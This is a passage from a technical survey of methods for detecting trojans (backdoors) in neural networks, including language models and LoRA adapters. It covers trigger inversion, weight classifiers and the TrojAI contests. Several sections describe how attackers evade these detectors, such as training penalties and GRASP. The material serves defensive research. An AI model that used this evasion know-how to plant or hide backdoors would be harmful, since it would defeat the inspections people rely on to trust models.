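The second formula is the one for pasting a patch, except that m and t are now unknown. x is a clean image, and f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image. The loss L is small when the network confidently outputs y. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which for a mask of ones and zeros is the number of pixels it covers. The mask can also take values between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can shrink it gradually by following gradients.

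The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the candidate stops working. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore adjusted λ during the search to keep the candidate working on more than 99% of the clean images.

### Deciding that a mask is too small

The search gives one mask size per class. To find an unusually small one, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The score of a class with mask size s is

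|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

For example, a ten-class network might have mask sizes of 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 30. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 69.5, and their median is 2.5. The last class therefore scores 69.5/(1.4826 × 2.5), or about 18.8, and none of the others reaches 2. With the mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 3, because its extreme value would inflate the standard deviation.

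The threshold applies to each class separately, so false alarms are more likely in a network with many classes. If mask sizes followed a normal curve exactly, the threshold would flag about 2.3% of clean classes by chance, and a clean ten-class network would have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm. Wang, Yao and colleagues found no suspicious classes in their clean networks, but in a trojaned network that recognised 1,283 faces, they flagged 23 untargeted classes along with the true target.

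### How the candidates compared with the planted triggers

The test detected all six trojaned networks in the original study, with scores above 3. The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but some were far smaller than the planted ones.

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
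| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the planted trigger was a white square in the corner, and the recovered trigger appeared in the same place. The last two networks came from another team, which had designed each trigger to excite particular neurons. In those two, the recovered trigger looked different from the planted one and appeared somewhere else, but it activated the same small group of neurons.

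Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatches. The network may not have learned the exact trigger, and the size penalty removes any pixels that aren't needed to activate the trojan. A recovered trigger is therefore better evidence of a trojan and its target than of the trigger the planter used.

### Large, numerous and class-specific triggers

Neural Cleanse needs the trojan's mask to be much smaller than the masks for the other classes, so a large trigger can defeat it. On traffic sign images 32 pixels wide, the outlier test failed once the planted square was wider than 14 pixels, which is about 19% of the image's area. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the network with 1,283 faces. Reaching a clean class tends to take a larger mask when there are more classes, so the mask for a larger trigger can still be small enough to be an outlier.

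Planting many trojans also weakens the outlier test, because small masks are no longer unusual. It became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets. The search still recovered the right triggers, so an inspector who looked at the masks could have noticed them.

The search can also miss triggers when several share one target. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine squares in different positions, one run found only one of them. They retrained the network to ignore the recovered trigger and searched again. Three rounds of this brought every trigger's attack success rate below 5%.

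Class-specific triggers are even harder to reconstruct. Casper and colleagues' strawberry patch makes the network label red wolves as geese but has no effect on other pictures, so a search for a mask that works on every picture would not find it. The inspector has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. This worked for one planted pair among the ten digits, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 pairs. Searching them all would take about 169 days on one graphics processor if each pair took 14.6 seconds, the time Neural Cleanse needed per class on the 1,283-face network.

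### Penalties against false triggers

The optimiser returns a mask for every class, even in a clean network. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the candidate trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. It worked because the network recognises airplanes, so it was not evidence of a trojan. In *TABOR* (2019), Guo, Wang and colleagues examined such false candidates and found that many were scattered, very large or placed over the main object.

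TABOR keeps the basic search and adds four penalties:

- The first penalises a large mask, along with any colour in the pattern outside the mask.
- The second penalises scatter, using the squared differences between neighbouring mask values.
- The third is L(f(x ⊙ (1 − m)), true class), which is high if the network can no longer recognise the picture after the masked part is gone. This discourages masks that cover the main object.
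- The fourth is L(f(m ⊙ t), y), which is high if the trigger alone, on a blank background, does not produce the target. This discourages parts of the mask that contribute little.

TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines size, scatter and how well the candidate works.

Guo and colleagues measured the overlap between recovered and planted masks with F1, which combines the share of the recovered area that is correct and the share of the planted area that was found. For a white square 8 pixels wide in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, TABOR scored 0.97 and Neural Cleanse 0.58. On ImageNet pictures, TABOR scored between 0.44 and 0.96 for black squares but never above 0.42 for a Firefox logo, so its penalties seem to suit plain, compact shapes.

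Guo and colleagues considered only triggers in the corners of an image, reasoning that a trigger in the middle would hide the main object. Casper and colleagues placed their patches at random, which may partly explain why people shown TABOR's images of those trojans did little better than chance.

### When the target is unknown

Searching every class took 5.2 hours for the network with 1,283 faces, and up to 17 days for more complex networks. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by running each search for about ten steps, then finishing it only for the 100 most promising classes and another 100 chosen at random.

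K-Arm, which a team from Purdue University developed further during TrojAI, chooses one class at a time. It favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that it does not drop the right class too soon. In one TrojAI network, the target's mask was still larger than many others in the fifth round of optimisation, so picking the smallest mask early would have missed the target. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with earlier methods.

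ABS (artificial brain stimulation) starts by raising the activation of inner neurons and measuring how the prediction changes. If stimulating a neuron pushes many different images towards one class, the inspector can optimise an input to excite that neuron, which gives a candidate trigger. This presumably works best when a few neurons produce most of the trojan's effect.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, searched for triggers without first choosing a target class. Their method, TopoTrigger, lowers the probability of the image's correct class and lets the network switch to any other. The first switch may not lead to the trojan's target, so TopoTrigger produces three candidate triggers, and the search for each new one favours triggers that differ from the earlier ones.

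TopoTrigger also penalises masks that split into separate regions. It treats the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value. As a threshold falls from 1 to 0, peaks emerge as separate islands and later merge. The penalty is the sum of (birth − death)² over all islands except the most prominent, where birth is the height at which an island emerges and death the height at which it merges with a higher one. If a mask has peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 joined by a ridge at 0.2, the lower peak adds (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. The optimiser can reduce this by lowering that peak or raising the ridge. Unlike a limit on size, this penalty allows a connected trigger of any shape or area.

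On the first four TrojAI image rounds, TopoTrigger had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for Neural Cleanse, 0.53 to 0.68 for ABS and 0.50 to 0.71 for TABOR, all older methods. Part of TopoTrigger's lead comes from a classifier that Hu and colleagues trained on labelled models to judge the candidate triggers. On the fourth round, TopoTrigger's ROC-AUC was 0.92 with 800 training models but 0.77 with 25. Even 0.77 is well above Neural Cleanse's 0.58, so the better candidates probably helped too. With the full training set, removing the reward for diversity lowered the score to 0.85, and removing the penalty on separate regions lowered it to 0.89.

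### Triggers that change the whole image

This kind of search can't recover triggers such as colour filters and image styles, because they have no fixed pattern. FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues proposed for such triggers, looks for a constant pattern in the network's activations instead. If a trojan works on any picture, a small set of activations should take nearly the same values on all triggered pictures, while the rest vary freely.

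FeatureRE splits the network into a first part A, which turns an image into activations, and a second part B, which turns those activations into an output. A small image-editing network G learns a change that can differ from picture to picture. The search minimises

L(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ t), y)

where m now selects activations instead of pixels, and t is the average of the selected activations over the edited images G(x). Three constraints keep the search from finding a trivial solution. The edited image must stay close to the original, the selected activations must vary little from one edited image to the next, and m may cover only about 5% of the activations. FeatureRE calls the model trojaned if replacing the selected activations produces the target more than 80% of the time.

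Wang, Mei and colleagues compared the methods on 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks for each type of trigger, using a collection of small images in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of networks each method classified correctly, so guessing would score 50.

| Method | Fixed patch | Colour filter | Slight warping | Pattern that differs for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95 | 83 | 78 | 58 |
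| K-Arm | 100 | 50 | 73 | 55 |
| FeatureRE | 98 | 93 | 93 | 95 |

TABOR scored between 50 and 53% on the last three types. K-Arm was perfect on patches but missed every network with a filter trojan, so its score on patches is very weak evidence of how it would do on other triggers.

An attacker can also make FeatureRE less accurate by training a trojaned network to mix the trojan's activations with ordinary ones. When Wang, Mei and colleagues did this, detection accuracy fell to 65%. The training also lowered the networks' clean accuracy from 94% to 87% and the trojan's ASR from almost 100% to 94%.

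### Words and two-part triggers

An optimiser can change a pixel's brightness gradually, but it can't turn one word into another in small steps. PICCOLO, another Purdue method from TrojAI, therefore represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It uses matrix multiplications in place of the usual step that splits text into tokens, so gradients can flow back to the probabilities. The optimiser inserts this blend of words into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences.

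PICCOLO takes the most likely words from the optimised blend of words and tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. It does not try to recover the exact trigger phrase. On 3,839 language models from three TrojAI rounds, about half of them trojaned, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

A blend of many words may cause the wrong output even if no single word in it does. A related method, DBS, deals with this by computing each word's weight from an adjustable score z:

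pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature T of 1. At T = 0.1, the first word has more than 99.9% of the weight. Starting with a low temperature tends to trap the search on a real word that isn't the trigger, so DBS lowers it gradually. (Models that write free text pose a harder problem, because the target text is unknown as well.)

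Some triggers need an image and a word together. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) planted such trojans in models that answer questions about images. In one version, the trojan worked 98.3% of the time with both parts of the trigger, 0.2% with the image alone and 1.1% with the word alone. A search that changes only the image or only the question will therefore almost always miss the trojan.

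In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) searched for the word and image parts of the trigger together. To find the word, they used the gradient to estimate which replacement would lower the loss most, made the swap and repeated. Optimising the image's pixels failed because these models first pass the picture through an object detector, which may ignore a patch of random colours. They instead added an optimised signal to the detector's description of every object it found. Adding the signal to only the top-ranked object reduced the ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.72.

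On models with two-part triggers, TIJO scored 0.92, while a method that analyses weights scored 0.60. Neural Cleanse, TABOR and DBS scored between 0.48 and 0.50, although TABOR reached 0.98 or better when the trigger was only in the image. TIJO makes its final decision with a classifier trained on labelled models, which an inspector with only a single suspect model would not have.

The success rate of a recovered two-part trigger separated trojaned models from clean ones barely better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.53. The optimiser controlled both the question and the detector's output, so it could often force a chosen answer from a clean model too. Sur and colleagues got their good results by using the lowest loss the search reached, which also reflects how confidently the model gives the wrong answer.

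### Clean networks with triggers of their own

Clean image networks also have small patterns that force a particular output. During TrojAI, these natural triggers caused many false alarms, especially in rounds whose networks had not had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs optimised to fool it. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray treats a candidate trigger as natural if it changes mostly the same internal features that distinguish the two classes involved, such as two traffic signs. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

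The planter can also use adversarial training to teach a network to respond to the exact trigger and ignore rough copies, which gives the optimiser a much narrower target. In some object-detection models from TrojAI, the recovered triggers had an attack success rate of only 50 to 70%. Optimised patches on clean models could also exceed 50%, so an inspector could not tell trojaned models from clean ones by success rate alone.

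Object detectors also take much more computation to scan, because the search has to consider many possible boxes in each image. Older methods took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, another Purdue method, searches only for polygon-shaped triggers and concentrates on the most promising boxes. It scanned a model in a few hundred seconds and averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

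### What makes a trojan detectable

Trigger inversion did well in TrojAI. The programme tallied results for this family of methods in 17 rounds, and the best method in each round had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.90 in 15 of them. But results depended heavily on the implementation. On the image networks of February 2021, three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. The tally also includes some detectors that never reconstruct a trigger, such as one that measures how sensitive a simulated agent's choices are to small changes in what it observes.

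A TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington studied what makes some trojans easier to detect than others. The team compared the ordinary task with the task a trojaned model learns, using a distance d that is 0 if their inputs and outputs have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger is meant to work, and β the frequency of triggered inputs in the trojaned task relative to the inputs they came from. If the trigger practically never occurs in ordinary data, the team's upper and lower bounds on the distance meet at

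d = βp / (1 + βp)

With β = 1, a trigger that works on every input gives d = 0.5. If the trigger works only on a class that makes up a tenth of the data, d falls to about 0.09, and also reducing β to 0.1 lowers d to about 0.01. The closer the two tasks are, the less there is for a detector to find. This is consistent with the difficulty inversion methods have with class-specific triggers.

A trojan that still works when its trigger changes slightly is easier to find, because the optimiser can approach the trigger from many directions. Researchers developed an attack called GRASP to test this idea. It changes how the network responds to inputs near the trigger, so that gradient-based inversion fails but the trojan works as well as before.

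## Recognising a trojaned model from its weights

A weight meta-classifier is an ordinary classifier trained to separate clean models from trojaned ones. Its training data is a large set of labelled models, each converted into a list of numbers. Most of the work is done in advance, so checking a new model takes little computation, whereas trigger inversion starts a new search for every suspect model. The inspector also doesn't have to guess what kind of trigger to look for.

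Choosing which numbers to give the classifier is difficult because a network may have hundreds of millions of weights, while a collection rarely contains more than a few thousand models. A classifier that used every weight could easily find accidental patterns that perfectly separate the clean and trojaned training models but fail on other models.

### The target class's row

The simplest signal comes from one layer, and finding it doesn't require models already labelled as clean or trojaned. An image classifier's final layer scores each class as a weighted sum of the features from the layer below, with one row of weights per class. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that the row for the trojan's target class tends to have an unusually high sum.

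They explain this by how training changes the rows. Each example changes the row for class i as follows:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

Here z is the list of features, η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 if the example is labelled i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the network's probability for class i. The bracket is positive only for examples labelled i, so a row gains the features of its own class and loses those of other classes. In most image networks these features can't be negative. A poisoned picture still has many features of its original class but carries the target label, so the target row gains features from every class in the data.

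To find such a row, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q-test, which checks whether the most extreme value in a small sample is an outlier. For a high value,

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose the rows of a five-class network sum to 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.1. Then Q = 1.8/2.1, or about 0.86. The 95% critical value for five numbers is 0.71, so the test flags the last class as a likely target.

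The test can miss a trojaned network that has more than one target. For example, if the sums were 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 4.0 and 4.1, Q would be only 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. The network that Casper and colleagues built has 16 targets, so it might well pass this test.

Fields and colleagues tried the method on 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI networks. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and falsely flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. When the trigger was a photo filter, at a threshold that falsely flagged 9% of clean networks, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2%, but its table gives 16%. In a separate network that estimated people's ages, planting the trojan raised the target row, but the row had started so low that it still didn't stand out.

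An attacker can also train the network with a penalty on the target row's average. When Fields and colleagues did this, the signal disappeared. Clean accuracy fell modestly, from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty also left many of the row's weights at nearly the same small negative value, which is easy to see in a plot.

The signal does not seem to carry over to language models. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for it in nine trojaned models that classify computer code and did not find it. This may be because the explanation for the signal depends on non-negative features, which language models often lack.

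### Norms and singular values

Earlier layers have no row for each class, so researchers summarise their weights in other ways, commonly with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A trojaned network has to react strongly to a small trigger, so one might expect its norms to be larger.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to detect trojans from the norms of a network's weights in a TrojAI round of image classifiers. The average norm separated trojaned from clean networks no better than guessing, but a classifier given the norm of each set of weights separately was right 64% of the time. The norms evidently contain some information about trojans, though Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

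The singular values of a weight matrix W measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. For example, a matrix that triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1. Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so analysing them is often called eigenvalue analysis. If a trojan makes a layer amplify one direction, the largest singular values may change.

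A TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute built classifiers from singular values, norms, averages, extremes and other simple weight statistics. The classifiers had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, simulated agents and language. They scored 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in a later malware round.

### Why the order of neurons matters

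Norms and singular values stay the same when someone reorders a network's neurons, but the individual entries of a weight matrix do not. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons. The first has input weights (1, 2) and output weight 5, and the second has input weights (3, 4) and output weight 6. Swapping the neurons changes the input matrix from

(1, 2), (3, 4) to (3, 4), (1, 2)

and the output weights from (5, 6) to (6, 5). Each neuron still receives the same inputs and makes the same contribution to the output, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the first entry of the matrix has changed from 1 to 3.

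*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) notes that hidden neurons have no inherent order. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements, and two training runs from different random starting points generally end in different ones. A classifier that compares the first weight of each model would then be comparing weights from unrelated neurons. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose. The problem is smaller when all the models come from the same pretrained network, because fine-tuning tends to leave each neuron in roughly the same role.

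One remedy is to sort all the weights of a layer by size. Both matrices in the example then become 1, 2, 3, 4. Sorting keeps every value but removes the information about which weights belong to the same neuron.

Another remedy is a permutation-invariant network, a classifier whose structure guarantees the same output for every arrangement. For a function of three inputs, with terms up to squares and products, there are normally 13 coefficients to learn. If the output must not depend on the order of the inputs, the function reduces to

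f(x) = a + bΣxᵢ + cΣxᵢ² + d(Σxᵢ)²

which has four coefficients, however many inputs there are. A weight matrix needs a more elaborate version because its rows and columns can move separately.

A TrojAI team at SRI, an American research institute, built such networks. In a round where the models to be inspected were malware detectors, a classifier that took raw weights as input had a ROC-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms of weights and singular values. Processing raw weights took so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. SRI's invariant classifiers often scored below the leading methods, so invariance to reordering was not enough to make a good detector.

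### A linear classifier on individual weights

Huster and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They tested whether a linear classifier could separate clean models from trojaned ones using each weight as a feature. Their standard version has four steps.

1. Divide each set of weights by its standard deviation and subtract the corresponding weights of a reference model.
2. Train a small classifier on each set of weights and keep the 25 sets that work best on models held out from training.
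3. Within those sets, keep the 1,000 individual weights that best separate trojaned from clean models.
4. Train a logistic regression, which adds up the chosen weights with learned multipliers and converts the total into a probability that the model is trojaned.

The third step ranks weights by how far their individual ROC-AUC is from 0.5. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the classifier can give it a negative multiplier.

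The table compares this method's ROC-AUC with the best competing entry in each TrojAI round.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Simulated agents | 0.89 | 1.00 |

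The same procedure worked in every round but one, while the competing methods were usually tailored to a single round. The reference model helped in several rounds. Without it, the score in round 15 fell from 0.97 to 0.90.

Round 13 was the exception because its test models differed from its training models, in their triggers and more generally. A classifier like this learns how trojans changed the weights in one collection of models, and those changes may not appear in models from another source.

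Sorting the weights greatly improved trojan detection in networks trained from random starting points. Huster and colleagues tested this on networks from a 2022 contest described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten-digit networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classify traffic signs. But it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for TrojAI's fine-tuned ResNets. An inspector therefore has to know something about how the suspect model was trained before deciding whether to sort its weights.

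The method generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same design. One early language round had only about 23 for each combination of design and task, and many of the classifiers did poorly. The method needed fewer models for small networks trained on pictures of clothing, where 20 were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95 when the weights were sorted.

Huster and colleagues also used the clothing networks to test the classifier on unfamiliar triggers. They trained it on networks with a watermark trigger and tested it on networks with a checkerboard trigger, then did the reverse. It scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorted weights, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without sorting. With sorted weights, the classifier had therefore learned something that the two kinds of trojan share, though all the networks came from the same small-scale training procedure.

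### Classifying models by their responses

A meta-classifier can also use a model's outputs, which do not depend on the order of its neurons. The builder needs inputs to which trojaned and clean models respond differently, even though none contains the true trigger.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, learned such inputs by optimisation. They started with a few images z₁ to z_M, fed them to many labelled networks, and adjusted the images and a classifier h together to minimise

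Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λΣₘR(z_m)

Here fₙ(z_m) is the list of class scores that network n gives to image m, and cₙ records whether that network is trojaned. The loss L is small when h classifies the network correctly, and R penalises speckled images.

Kolouri and colleagues trained around 2,000 networks on most of their image collections and used different triggers for training and testing. The ROC-AUC was close to 1 on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, 0.96 on traffic signs, and 0.94 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Random noise images also worked on the digits but were unreliable on traffic signs and the reduced ImageNet, so optimising the images mattered for harder tasks.

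*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a similar method in which the inspector trains the labelled models. These shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect, so the inspector needs only about 2% as much data as the suspect's maker used. To prepare for unknown trojans, the inspector draws each planted trojan's settings at random from a wide range. With ten learned inputs, MNTD had an average ROC-AUC of 0.97 across images, speech, text and tabular data. It needs only the suspect's outputs, so it can check a model whose weights are secret.

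MNTD did much worse in the 2022 contest, where Mazeika and colleagues trained the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones. It scored a ROC-AUC of 0.63, while the winning team scored 0.9998, partly by applying a simple classifier to summary statistics of each layer's weights. Making a trojan hard to detect from a few outputs evidently did not remove its traces from the weights.

*ArcGen* (2025) is meant to make response-based detection work on network designs absent from the classifier's training data. When the inspector's shadow models and the suspect model used different ImageNet classes, ArcGen's ROC-AUC was up to 14% higher than MNTD's.

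### Why larger models are harder to check

A trojan has to change a model's output, but in a large model it can spread that change over more weights. Suppose the trigger has to raise the target's score by 1, and each feature it activates has a value of 1. If the change is spread equally over 100 weights, each has to rise by 0.01, but over 10,000 weights each has to rise by only 0.0001, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between training runs.

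The team at the International Computer Science Institute held the task and trigger type fixed and found that detection was less accurate for larger models. Size may not be the only cause, because larger models also give the classifier more features, so it needs more training examples, and networks of different designs are hard to compare.

How easily a trojan can be found probably depends on spare capacity, meaning how much larger the model is than its task requires. In TrojAI's early question-answering models, Huster and colleagues found trojans more easily in Electra and DistilBERT than in the more complex RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make trojans more conspicuous by using models no larger than necessary. Developers of general-purpose language models would find this advice hard to follow, because they want as much capacity as they can afford.

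*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) illustrates the effect of size in adapters, the small sets of extra weights that LoRA trains and people often share separately from the original model. Each adapter had 196 update matrices. The detector computed the Frobenius norm of each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's size, and took the standard deviation of the results.

For a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 trojaned adapters scored above all four clean ones, and the trojan shifted the score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the ROC-AUC was about 0.64, and none of the 19 weight statistics reached 0.70. The trojan shifted that model's score by only about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, which was less than the effect of the random seed that sets the starting point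 of training.

The larger model was not harder to trojan. Fifteen poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 96% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 25% in one run with the smaller model. The perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters is also less reliable than it looks, because four clean adapters are too few to estimate well how much clean adapters vary.

Detectors that learn from many features may work better. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of trojaned and clean adapters in held-out tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. *PEFTGuard* (2024) trained a detector on a large collection of labelled adapters and found that it could recognise trojans in other types and sizes of adapter without further training. These results show that adapters can carry strong traces of trojans, but an inspector still has to build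 or find a suitable collection of labelled adapters.

### From a score to a trigger

Most weight classifiers produce only a probability that the model is trojaned. The final-layer test also suggests a target, but none of the methods so far gives the inspector a trigger to test on an input, so a false alarm is hard to dismiss. An inspector with many models could use a weight classifier as a quick first check, then run trigger inversion on the models it flags.

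Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its original can reveal more. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and found that the directions with the largest singular values corresponded to newly learned behaviours. Monitoring activations along those directions in commercial models revealed training on mathematics, emoji use and writing prompts for an image generator.

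Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and recovered part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the original model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it, plus a separate reference, but no trojaned models. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's in one matrix, and let x_k be the signal that normally reaches that matrix when the input is token k, a word or part of a word. The first step measures how strongly the change in weights acts on each token:

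σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

This number is nearly useless by itself, because fine-tuning strengthens the response to many of the same tokens whatever it teaches. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

If a common word scores 10 in the suspect model and averages 10 in clean models, its z-score is 0. Suppose "ledger" scores 4 in the suspect model and averages 2 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z-score is 10, so it ranks above the common word despite its lower raw score.

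One planted trigger, "Quartz ledger:", made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It also ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary trojaned models that Khilar counted, which came from two model families.

The comparison still depends on how the models were trained. In one test, the clean models had a different training recipe from the comparison set, and an early version of the method wrongly flagged two of the six as trojaned. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

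An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method by adding a penalty on the trigger's score during training. Khilar tried this with two triggers, and the method failed on both at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. In another experiment, restoring the original values of all the weights the method examines left the attack success rate at 97%, so the trojan does not depend on the trace of the trigger in those weights.

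All the models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, so it is unknown whether the trace would appear in larger ones. Khilar also cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a trojan from any efficient inspection. Those proofs do not cover trojans planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data, the method Khilar and most other researchers use.

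## What the detection contests measured and why these methods won

Much of the evidence for trigger inversion and weight classifiers comes from two contests, TrojAI and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. Both asked for software that examines a trained network and estimates how likely it is to contain a trojan. The best entries were often nearly perfect. In a very different test, a survey by Casper and colleagues, people who saw the combined output of nine interpretability tools picked the right trigger only 49% of the time.

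### How TrojAI worked

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and began it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing trojans as well as detecting them. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, came out in January 2026.

The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and can't check the training data. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, with a trojan that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The agency wanted software that could find such a trojan before anyone used the model. It funded four main contractors (ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI), which worked with university groups such as the Purdue team. NIST and three other organisations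 handled the testing.

Each round used its own kind of model. The test team published a training set labeled to show which models were trojaned, and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. Contestants received scores on the test set, and the team used the holdout set to check whether they had overfitted their detectors to the test set. The team produced 19,264 models in all, about half of them trojaned, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

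Contestants packed each detector into a Singularity container, a single file that holds a program and the software it needs. NIST ran the container on the hidden models without a network connection. It then posted the results on a public leaderboard, as Majurski and colleagues describe. A team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours.

This arrangement also kept people out of the inspection. Reese and colleagues argue that if the organisers had sent out the test models, researchers could perhaps have solved some cases by hand, which would have defeated the aim of automated detection. A TrojAI detector therefore did not have to produce anything that a person could understand.

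### Cross-entropy, ROC-AUC and fidelity

The early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model a probability p of being trojaned, the penalty is

−ln p for a trojaned model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. The target in the early rounds was half of that, 0.345. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and giving it 0.999 costs 6.9.

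Teams could improve their cross-entropy without getting better at telling trojaned models from clean ones. In a December 2022 round on models that detect malicious PDF files, one entry gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another entry from the same team used a wider range of probabilities and had a higher cross-entropy, 0.244, but also a higher ROC-AUC, 0.992. TrojAI later made ROC-AUC its main measure, which would put the second entry ahead of the first.

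Rounds on removing trojans used a different score, called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so fidelity measures only how much accuracy the repair preserved. In the image round, an SRI method that rejects suspicious inputs scored 0.79, while pruning weights scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues still consider complete trojan removal unsolved.

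### Results for images, text and simulated agents

The table gives results from some of the rounds. It counts only detectors that had a cross-entropy below 0.5, had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and analysed more than half of the models.

| Round | Task of the models | Teams with a qualifying detector | Average ROC-AUC of those detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classification | 2 | 0.90 |
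| September 2022 | Image classification | 6 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 1 | 0.90 |
| April 2021 | Judging whether reviews are positive | 3 | 0.91 |
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 4 | 0.88 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 3 | 0.94 |
| August 2023 | Simulated agents | 5 | 0.99 |
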